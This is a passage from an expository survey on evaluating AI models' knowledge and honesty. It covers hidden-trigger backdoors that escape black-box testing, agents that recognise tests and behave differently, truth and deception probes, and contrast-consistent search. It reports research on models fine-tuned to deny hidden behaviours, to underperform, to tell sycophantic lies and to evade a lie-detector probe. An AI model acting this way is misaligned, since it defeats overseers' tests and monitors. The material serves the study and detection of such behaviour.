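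A further condition is that the agent's goals must mean what the assessor intends. If people had trained the SmartVault's AI on their own judgements of videos, it might treat "the diamond is safe" as "the video shows a diamond". Its bets would then reveal only what the camera was going to show. The theorem avoids this problem because it defines goals in terms of the true state of the environment.

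### Testers who rarely meet the trigger

Testers see only a sample of an agent's behaviour, not its whole policy. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong they can be about a model with a hidden switch. On most inputs the switch is off, and the model's outputs are identical to those of a safe model. Certain inputs, called triggers, turn the switch on and make the outputs harmful. Triggers are rare in testing but common in use, which can happen without anyone planning it. For example, a company might test a self-driving car on data that contain little snow and then sell it in a snowy region.

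The simplest kind of tester draws *m* random inputs from the test data. Let *q* be the share of triggers in testing and *r* their share in deployment. Each output has a loss, which is a score from 0 to 1 for how bad it is, and *L* is the gap between the average loss on triggers and on other inputs. The tester wants to estimate the average loss in deployment. Whatever method the tester uses, its expected error in the worst case is at least

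(*rL*/4)(1 − *q*)^*m*.

Suppose that one test input in 10,000 is a trigger, the tester draws 1,000 inputs, half of the inputs in deployment are triggers, and the loss gap is 1. The chance that the tester draws no trigger is (1 − 0.0001)^1,000, or about 0.905, and the expected error is at least 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. If the tester draws no trigger, a safe model and the model with the switch produce the same outputs. But the safe model would have an average loss of 0 in deployment and the model with the switch would have one of 0.5, and no single estimate can be close to both.

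More testing solves this particular problem. With about 30,000 samples, the tester has a 95% chance of encountering a trigger, and the bound falls to 0.006.

A tester might also do better by choosing each input based on earlier answers. To rule this out, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random, so that every input the tester could choose has the same chance *q* of being one. The expected error is then at least (*qL*/4)(1 − *mq*), which is 0.0000225 with the numbers above, about 5,000 times smaller than before. The bound is so weak because scattering the triggers makes them as rare in deployment, on average, as in testing. The model's average loss is then only about 0.0001, so a tester who declared it perfectly safe would be off by only that amount.

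Srivastava uses cryptography to make triggers that are common in deployment but still hidden from a clever tester. Each input now has two parts, *x* and *y*, and is a trigger only if a secret function *f* turns *y* into *x*. The function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a key. Someone with the key can find a matching *y* for any *x*, so every input in deployment can be a trigger. A tester without the key has almost no chance of finding a trigger in any feasible number of attempts.

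This result requires that the tester cannot compute *f* even in the easy direction. Otherwise the tester could pick any *y*, compute *x* and submit the pair. The result also relies on standard but unproved cryptographic assumptions. Most importantly, it applies to a carefully designed switch, and Srivastava doesn't claim that typical trained models contain anything like it.

### An uneven comparison

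Srivastava argues that looking inside the model avoids these limits, but the two kinds of tester are not compared on equal terms. The white-box tester is assumed to have a working probe for the hidden switch and may draw samples from deployment, which the black-box testers never see.

Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time, both on triggers and on other inputs. To estimate the average loss to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, Srivastava's formula requires about 15,400 samples from deployment and as many from testing. But a black-box tester with samples from deployment could run the model on them and average the losses. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages that Srivastava's proof also uses, 185 samples would be enough. Most of the advantage in this comparison therefore comes from having samples from deployment.

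Getting the probe is the hard part, because training one usually requires examples of the triggers, and a tester who has those has already found the problem. Srivastava also notes that the scattered triggers form no cluster in the model's internal features and that the cryptographic switch leaves no structured pattern in the weights. Both would therefore defeat some existing white-box defences as well.

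Access to the weights offers one way to attack the cryptographic switch. The model computes *f*, so its weights must contain the function in some form, and a tester who found it could construct a trigger. This would fail if the designer had scrambled the network in the way ARC worries about.

### Agents that can recognise a test

An agent might also behave well in tests because it can tell that they are tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks when tests can verify that an agent is *aligned*, meaning that it follows the intended objectives whether or not someone is testing it. On this definition, tests verify an agent's alignment only if no agent with different objectives would produce the same results.

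The theorem assumes that the tests cover a finite number of interactions, that agents may respond to clues that they are being tested, and that there are two agents with different objectives that behave identically throughout the tests but differently elsewhere. It follows that the tests can't distinguish these two agents. The third assumption nearly states the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility.

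Santos-Grueiro gives the example of agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails line the bridge across the lava, but in deployment they appear only half the time. One agent avoids the lava everywhere. Another avoids the lava when it sees guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut through it. Both agents pass every test. A tester who thought of removing the guardrails would expose the second agent, but would still miss one that reacts to some other clue.

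Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how differently such an agent can act in testing and deployment. Let *I* be the information, in nats, that the agent's observations carry about whether it is being tested. The probability of any action can differ by at most √(2*I*) between the two settings. If *I* is 0.02 nats, about 3% of the information needed to identify a test with certainty, the limit is 20 percentage points. Testers can therefore reduce the problem without examining the agent's internal states by making tests look more like real use. A 20-point difference would still matter a great deal if the action were dangerous.

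To show that such agents can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to comply when explicit signals mark a test and to behave differently when the context only implies one. Ordinary supervised training was enough to produce this behaviour, though the experiment doesn't show how often it arises by accident. Access to the model's internals would not automatically show whether it is aligned either. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects robust alignment and not a habit tied to the test.

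### How the results fit together

Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict the results of Srivastava and Santos-Grueiro, because it rests on a different assumption about untested inputs. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is competent at every goal in a large family, while Srivastava and Santos-Grueiro allow a model to do anything on untested prompts. Richens and colleagues' test environment was also small enough to question exhaustively, with 20 states, five actions and therefore 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, which is too many to test.

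The competence condition is also close to what a safety tester is trying to establish. An agent that fails whenever a trigger appears doesn't meet the condition, but a tester who has seen only successes can't know that. A tester who assumed competence to interpret the agent's behaviour would be assuming what the test is meant to establish.

Behaviour is enough when there is independent reason to think that an agent can achieve the goals in question and is trying to, as there may be for a system that plays a game well against all opponents. The case for examining internal states is stronger when the agent may be holding back, or when the assessor wouldn't think to try the inputs that matter. None of these theorems shows that examining internal states works in such cases; that takes experiments, including ones on model organisms that compare this method with simply questioning the model.

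### What auditors ask for and what they get

The argument over auditors' access is older than these theorems. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need both white-box access and *outside-the-box* access, or information about how a company trained, tested and deployed a system. As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading private systems had black-box access and limited documentation.

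An auditor with white-box access to a model can use gradients, which measure how small changes to an input affect the output, to search for inputs that make the model misbehave. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running such searches on open models and then trying the resulting inputs on the closed ones. Auditors who can retrain a model can also look for dormant abilities. In several studies, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training, which suggests that the training had suppressed the harmful abilities without removing them.

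Casper and colleagues also gave an example closer to assessing knowledge. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only try many conversations and look for signs that it does. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to tell from the model's internal representations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model probably can't adapt its answers to the user's politics.

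This reasoning is sound, but it may seldom apply. A model that understands political conversation at all will probably represent such an obvious fact about the user. The classifier would then succeed, and the auditor would still not know whether the model uses the information. A classifier's failure is also weaker evidence of absence than it seems, because the model might represent the information in a form that the classifier can't detect.

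*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit. Auditors can query an AI system repeatedly and use the same methods whatever its internal design, with less risk of leaks than deeper access would bring. The paper also argues that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this guarantee doesn't hold for a system that behaves differently when it detects a test.

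The main objection to deeper access is security. An evaluator who can see the probabilities of output tokens could work out a model's size, and one who can see activations and gradients could reconstruct some of its weights. Casper and colleagues proposed letting auditors run their own analyses remotely, through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in secure rooms at the company. They pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. They acknowledged that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure enough was still an open problem.

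Two years later, black-box access was still common, but Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators of some recent models had more time and could read the model's written reasoning. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days.

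Some companies had gone beyond black-box access by letting outsiders fine-tune models on their own data or see the probabilities of output tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic had also given government institutes in the UK and the US details of their safety classifiers. Charnock and colleagues consider grey-box access "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. But as of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, though they relied on public information and may have missed private arrangements. On that evidence, the companies that built closed models were still almost the only ones using probes and other internal readings on them.

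## Probes trained on labelled examples

Designers usually train a probe on statements already labelled true or false. The probe is useful only if it also works on unlabelled statements, so much of the research concerns how much new statements can differ from the training examples before the probe fails.

### From statements to a classifier

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built a dataset of 6,084 true and false sentences. For five topics, they used tables of facts about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies. They made true sentences by pairing an entry with one of its own properties ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and false ones by taking the property from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For a sixth topic, ChatGPT generated well-known scientific facts and their opposites, which two people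 checked.

The designer then has to choose which layer and token position to read. Common choices of position are the last token, where the model has processed the whole statement, and an average over all the tokens of a reply. Azaria and Mitchell tried five of the 32 layers of OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook. Their classifier was a small neural network that took an activation of 4,096 numbers and output the probability that the statement was true. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by learning which facts about a topic such as cities go together.

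The classifier was most accurate at layer 20, averaging 71%, compared with 64% at the last layer, which is more specialised for predicting the next token. Accuracy at layer 20 ranged from 61% on statements about animals to 81% on statements about cities. With activations from Llama 2 7B, the average reached 83%. When Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7b a few labelled examples and asked it to judge the statements itself, it was right only 54% of the time. The classifier was also only 54% accurate with sentence encodings from BERT, an older and smaller model, so its higher accuracy with the other models' activations probably did not come from superficial features of the wording.

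An activation has thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on only a few hundred examples can fit coincidences in the training data. Vera kept all versions of a question together in either the training set or the test set. He also retrained the probes on shuffled labels, and their AUROC fell to about chance, as it should. Several of his probes still did much better on their training questions than on the test questions.

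### How a linear probe works

Most later probes are linear, which means that they take a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation *h* and add a constant *b*. If *w* is the list of weights, *logistic regression* turns the total into a probability that the statement is true:

*p* = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 3 gives 0.95 and a total of −3 gives 0.05. Training adjusts *w* and *b* so that true statements get probabilities near 1 and false ones near 0, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small.

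The *difference-of-means* method computes *w* without such fitting, by subtracting the average activation for the false statements from the average for the true ones. The score is *w*·*h*, and a natural cut-off is halfway between the scores of the two averages.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the training set had two true statements at (5, 1) and (2, 4) and two false ones at (3, 1) and (0, 4). The averages are (3.5, 2.5) and (1.5, 2.5), so a probe that uses the difference of means, (2, 0), ignores the second number. It gives one false statement a score of 6 and one true statement a score of only 4, so its AUROC is 0.75. Logistic regression can use the sum of the two numbers, which is 6 for both true statements and 4 for both false ones. With weights (3, 3) and a constant of −15, it separates them perfectly.

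Now suppose that on a new topic a true statement is at (4, 0) and a false one is at (1, 5). Their sums are 4 and 6, so the earlier pattern is reversed.

| Statement | Activation | Logistic regression, probability of "true" | Difference of means, score (cut-off 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, training | (5, 1) | 0.95 | 10 |
| True, training | (2, 4) | 0.95 | 4 |
| False, training | (3, 1) | 0.05 | 6 |
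| False, training | (0, 4) | 0.05 | 0 |
| True, new topic | (4, 0) | 0.05 | 8 |
| False, new topic | (1, 5) | 0.95 | 2 |

Logistic regression gets every training example right but both new statements wrong. The difference of means gets half of the training examples wrong but both new statements right. These numbers are invented to show what can happen, and either method may do better on real data.

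### Models that are wrong only for Bob

A probe is most useful when the model's own answers are wrong. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) created such cases by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. Fine-tuning each of eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets produced 96 quirky models.

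Bob's errors are systematic. On addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects the correct answer, 68. When asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he looks only for words such as "not" and "never" in the second sentence.

Mallen and colleagues also ranked the questions by difficulty, for example by the size of the smaller number in a sum. In their main test, they trained probes only on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and applied them to the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. This imitates an overseer who can check a model's answers to easy questions and wants the truth about hard ones. The training data are ambiguous, much as in the SmartVault example, because a probe that tracks what is true and a probe that tracks what the model is about to say would both match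 Alice's labels.

Whether a probe learned to track the truth or the model's answers depended largely on the layer. Early layers contained little information about either. In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's questions usually still tracked the truth on Bob's, while in later layers some tracked the model's wrong answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer with at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance on the kind of questions used for training. If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, for example, they would choose the first layer to reach 0.88.

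The measure of success was how much of the gap between two AUROCs a probe recovered. The lower AUROC came from a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and the higher one from a probe trained on correct labels with Alice in the prompt. On hard questions these averaged 0.53 and 0.87. The best probe used logistic regression on contrast pairs, so it had the model's activations for both possible answers to each question. It reached 0.79 on hard questions, recovering about 75% of the gap, and recovered 89% when the training questions covered all levels of difficulty.

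With ordinary activations, the difference of means and logistic regression performed almost equally in the main test, at 69% and 68%. The difference of means generalised better from easy to hard questions when Alice was in the prompt throughout. The best probe recovered 92% of the gap on review sentiment but only 40% on science questions. On two datasets, the models hardly learned Bob's errors, so the gap was too small to give meaningful percentages.

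Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's answers without examples of them. For each of Alice's easy questions, they listed a probe's outputs at every layer, and fitted a multidimensional bell curve to these lists. A new question counted as anomalous if its list was far from the centre of the curve, allowing for how the outputs normally vary together. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95, and were almost perfect on arithmetic. Such a detector can flag an unreliable answer, but it doesn't provide the right one.

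The conditions in these experiments favoured the probes. The training that taught the models Bob's errors also rewarded them for working out the right answers for Alice, which encouraged them to keep representing the truth. A single name in the prompt showed whether to give Alice's or Bob's answer, and nothing in the training encouraged the models to hide their knowledge.

### Is there one truth direction?

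Azaria and Mitchell's success on new topics suggested that a model might represent truth in the same way whatever a statement is about. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, tested the method and found that probes trained on statements without "not" failed to correctly classify the same statements with "not" added.

A probe that works on one kind of statement can get another kind backwards. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that were almost perfect on simple affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of those statements, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they scored false statements above true ones almost every time. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

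In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used larger models to defend the idea of a linear truth direction. They found that difference-of-means directions generalised better than other linear probes to new kinds of data. Some probes, however, tracked how probable a text was rather than whether it was true.

In 2024 Bürger and colleagues proposed that probes have trouble with negation because truth occupies two dimensions. One direction tracks truth in general, and the other reverses when a statement is negated. Suppose a true affirmative statement is at (1, 2) and a false one at (−1, −2), while a true negated statement is at (1, −2) and a false one at (−1, 2). The difference of means for the affirmative statements alone is (2, 4). A probe using this direction gives the true negated statement a score of −6 and the false one a score of 6, so it misclassifies both. If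 the training data include both affirmative and negated statements, the second coordinate averages out and the difference becomes (2, 0), which classifies all four correctly.

Two dimensions did not cover every case. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. But these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model gave up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. They did no better when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that the user expected false statements.

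A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has truth directions of varying generality, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of general and specific ones. This would explain why earlier researchers reached opposite conclusions. Ying and colleagues could also use the angle between two probes' directions to predict how well one probe would do on the data used to train the other. The angle accounted for 98% of the variation in performance when they ignored dimensions in which activations hardly vary, and 56% when they included them.

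The combined probe's training data included sycophantic lies, which makes its results less reassuring for an assessor. A general direction is little help in detecting an unfamiliar kind of lie if finding the direction requires examples of that kind. More varied training data does help, though. Ying and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well.

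### Knowing a fact as ranking its answers

A model might represent an answer as doubtful without having any idea of the right one, so a probe that classifies single statements may detect uncertainty and not knowledge. This is one reason why Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge by ranking answers, as they did for the Volvo bus. Their formal definition treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris. Let *q* be any phrasing of the question, *a* any phrasing of the right answer and *a′* any plausible wrong answer of the same kind, such as London. A scoring method *S* gives each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact according to *S* is

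*K*(*S*) = the share of all combinations of *q*, *a* and *a′* for which *S*(*q*, *a*) > *S*(*q*, *a′*).

Knowledge is full (*K* = 1) when every right answer scores higher than every wrong one under every phrasing. An *external* score may use only the model's output probabilities, while an *internal* score may also use its activations. The model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average *K* than every external score and the difference is statistically significant.

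Comparing a probe with every external score is hard in practice. Gekhman and colleagues compared a linear probe with three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer true when asked. Of these, the third performed best in every setting. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and phrased each question only one way.

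The probe was trained mainly on questions the model had answered correctly, so that it would learn to separate answers the model knew to be right from wrong ones. Its average advantage of 40% over the external scores is relative, so it could mean a *K* of 0.7 instead of 0.5. Some of this advantage may come from the probe's training on labelled answers, which the external scores did not use.

On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts. This limits how much knowledge a developer can recover by generating many answers and using the probe to select one. That method raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the candidates by hand, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

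### A false statement and a lie

A probe for truth and a probe for lying have different targets. A model that repeats a common misconception says something false, but it isn't lying if it has no better information. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for *knowing falsehoods*, which are statements the model believes to be false, whether or not they are.

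| | The model believes the statement | The model believes it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | Honest and correct | Knowing falsehood that happens to be true |
| The statement is false | Honest mistake | Lie |

Labelling a reply as a lie requires evidence of what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy by questioning the model about its beliefs and checking that its answers are consistent. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence. The conversation may already contain the relevant fact, for instance in the output of a program the agent ran. The model may state the fact once researchers remove the pressure to say otherwise. Or the model may have done well in training that required it to learn the fact.

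Only the first kind of evidence is visible in the transcript. The difference matters because the same words can be honest in one case and a lie in another. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies from four open models, includes cases where a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found 190 replies from Llama 3.3 70B that read, in full, "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

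On the full set of hazardous questions, the benchmark's standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12, so it mostly ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. The same type of probe ranked the replies well at the model's middle layer, but with its usual threshold it still flagged none of the lies. A good ranking on this dataset is weak evidence that a probe detects what the model knows, because a rule that checks only whether the reply denies knowing the answer gets an AUROC of 0.92. Of the 139 lies, 125 are such denials.

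Al Zami and colleagues therefore built a difference-of-means direction for knowledge instead of lying. They used 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and followed every question with the same denials. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. It may partly reflect the style of the questions, since a text classifier could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time.

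### Whether deception probes transfer

Researchers usually train a deception probe by instructing a model to be honest in some conversations and deceptive in others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported in 2025 that a linear probe trained this way caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found an error in the code that set the threshold. The corrected figure was 73.2%.

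Probes trained on instructed lies often do badly on other lies. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), probes on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters had an average AUROC of 0.99 on instructed lies and 0.67 on types of lie absent from their training. On one of these types, in which a model under pressure chooses a different answer from its usual one, the probes on two of the models did no better than about chance. Beyond roughly 560 training examples, more data made the probes better on instructed lies but slightly worse on the other types. Classifiers given only the text of the conversation, with no activations, scored between 0.78 and 0.91 on the instructed lies, so many of those lies could be detected from the wording alone.

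Lies that a model learns in training are even harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models to have a hidden behaviour and deny having it, and checked that the models' written reasoning showed awareness of it. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed as honest. Guessing scores 0.5. The Apollo-style probe fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on these models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked many of the replies correctly but its threshold was misplaced. A probe trained on the model's answer to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

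Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results, partly on the same fine-tuned models. They trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, nearly all of them written by other models. The probes combine activations from six layers, and some also combine activations from many tokens. To test a reply, they often add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The training examples were almost all falsehoods that can be identified from the transcript alone, but the probes also detected many that can't. On five of eight models with hidden goals, the probes separated false denials from honest ones with AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.997.

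On a model trained to do badly at mathematics, the score was only 0.63. It rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, which suggests that the model didn't otherwise represent itself as having the goal. If so, the error may have been in the label rather than the probe. Across the eight models, however, comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying a lie worked about as well as the best type of probe. Both had a median AUROC of 0.91. An assessor with grey-box access could have made this comparison.

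Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested agents that had a hidden task to complete alongside the user's. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. Performance was still improving when they had used all their training data, so larger datasets might widen this lead. The probe also takes far less compute to run than a second language model.

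### Larger models and strict thresholds

Deception probes tend to work better on more capable models. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors, two of them probes, on instructed lies from 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Each detector did better on models that scored higher on a general capability index, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family. Neither result shows that lies learned in training also become easier to detect as models grow.

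A probe can transfer from one model to another. Activations from different models are not directly comparable, so *Rift* (2026) describes each one by its similarity to the activations for 48 shared examples. A probe trained this way on Qwen could detect deception in two other models, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and lied only when instructed to. Transfer between model families was less reliable when the prompts were equal in length.

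*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive runs at low false-alarm rates. Its probe for falsified claims by tool-using agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but detected only 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. The agents ran on Google's Gemini, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe therefore had no access to Gemini's internal representations and could detect only signs of deception that GLM-4.7-Flash extracted from the text.

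If lies are rare, most of a monitor's alarms may be false. Suppose a model gives 100,000 replies and 100 of them are lies. A probe that catches 73.2% of lies with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 73 lies and 999 honest replies, so only about one alarm in 15 would be correct. Al Zami and colleagues found that none of six detectors caught half of the lies on any model when the detectors flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers. All these figures are for models not trained to evade the probe. Training a model against a probe can make the probe stop tracking its target, and *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes a model that learned to escape detection in this way.

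## Finding a truth direction without labels

Labelled examples become unreliable when the model knows more than the people labelling them. If the labellers share a mistake, a probe that fits their labels perfectly will track human opinion, much like ARC's human simulator. Even labellers who knew all the facts could still get the labels wrong, because the labels should record what the model knows. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that nobody has a well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows.

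In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which uses logic instead of labels. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so they looked for a direction in a model's activations that gives them opposite values. They hoped that few features other than truth would behave this way.

### How contrast-consistent search works

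CCS starts with a set of yes-or-no questions and does not need their answers. The researcher turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", then runs the model on both texts and records its activation at the last token of each.

The two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the final word and keep the difference in truth, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.

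Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and the second is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. If "Yes" is the right answer to half of the questions, the average is (5, 0) for the "Yes" texts and (−5, 0) for the "No" texts. Subtracting each group's average from its own texts leaves (0, 1) for every true text and (0, −1) for every false one. The average of all the texts together is (0, 0), so subtracting that instead would change nothing.

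This step needs a balanced set of questions. If "Yes" were always right, the "Yes" average would be (5, 1), and subtracting it would remove the information about truth as well. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that all the training sets in the original experiments were balanced, which requires some knowledge of the answers.

A linear probe then turns each adjusted activation into a probability that the text is true. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs:

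[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would satisfy this term, so the second term encourages confidence by penalizing the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to 0.

| *p*(yes) | *p*(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
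| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To answer a question, CCS averages *p*(yes) and 1 − *p*(no). For the pair (0.9, 0.2), this gives a probability of 0.85 that the answer is yes.

The pair (0.2, 0.9) has the same loss as (0.9, 0.2) but gives the opposite answer. CCS can therefore sort texts into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried both options on the test questions and reported whichever was more accurate, which requires labels. They also suggest a way to decide without labels, which is to join one statement from each group with "and". The result should be false, so the group it falls into should be the false one.

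### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, which covered tasks such as judging film reviews, identifying topics and completing stories. They compared it with *zero-shot prompting*, asking the model directly without examples. To make the comparison fair, they moved the model's cut-off so that half of its answers fell on each side.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for zero-shot prompting and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. These averages exclude the model T0, which had already trained on nine of the ten datasets. The difference between CCS and zero-shot prompting varied widely by model. CCS raised accuracy from 58.8% to 71.5% on T5 but lowered it from 64.3% to 62.1% on RoBERTa. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged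 71.8% on other datasets.

To test whether CCS could recover the truth when a model's answers were wrong, the researchers began some prompts with incorrectly answered questions. Most of the models answered as well as before. The exception was UnifiedQA, whose zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the model's activations still contained the right answers. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than the false answers. The choice of activations also mattered, as the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5% when it used those from UnifiedQA's decoder, the part that produces the output.

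A simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), did nearly as well. PCA finds the direction along which data vary most. Applied to the differences between the two activations in each pair, it averaged 70.1%, even though it doesn't use the consistency rule. Most of the success of CCS therefore seems to come from the contrast pairs and not from the loss.

### Arbitrary features can satisfy the loss

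Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the loss perfectly. Let *h* be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the others, and let the probe output *p*(yes) = *h* and *p*(no) = 1 − *h*. The loss is then

[*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0.

The property could be anything, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. A second theorem shows that for any probe, another probe can have the same loss but give any answers we like. To reverse the answer to a question, we subtract both probabilities from 1. This theorem uses a corrected loss, because the original one is biased towards low probabilities. For example, reversing (0.9, 0.2) gives (0.1, 0.8), which lowers the original loss from 0.05 to 0.02.

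The theorems don't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can represent every property. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, including one with film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Each contrast pair labelled a review "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest.

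A probe that detected only the word "Shed" would have a high loss, because both texts in a pair end with the same word. If it output 0.95 for both, the loss would be 0.9² + 0.95², or about 1.71. But a probe can respond to the combination of word and label, giving a high probability to "positive" with "Shed" and to "negative" with "Banana". The table uses invented probabilities to compare such a probe with one that tracks the truth.

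| Review | Added word | Truth probe: *p*(positive), *p*(negative) | Word probe: *p*(positive), *p*(negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Shed | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| Favourable | Banana | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 |
| Unfavourable | Shed | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| Unfavourable | Banana | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.05, 0.95 |

For a favourable review with "Banana", the truth probe's loss is [0.95 − (1 − 0.05)]² + 0.05² = 0.0025. The word probe's loss is [0.05 − (1 − 0.95)]² + 0.05², which is also 0.0025. The losses are equal in every other row too, although the word probe is right about only half of the reviews. Subtracting the averages doesn't distinguish the two probes either, because "Shed" and "Banana" are equally common among the "positive" texts, so the combination averages out as truth does.

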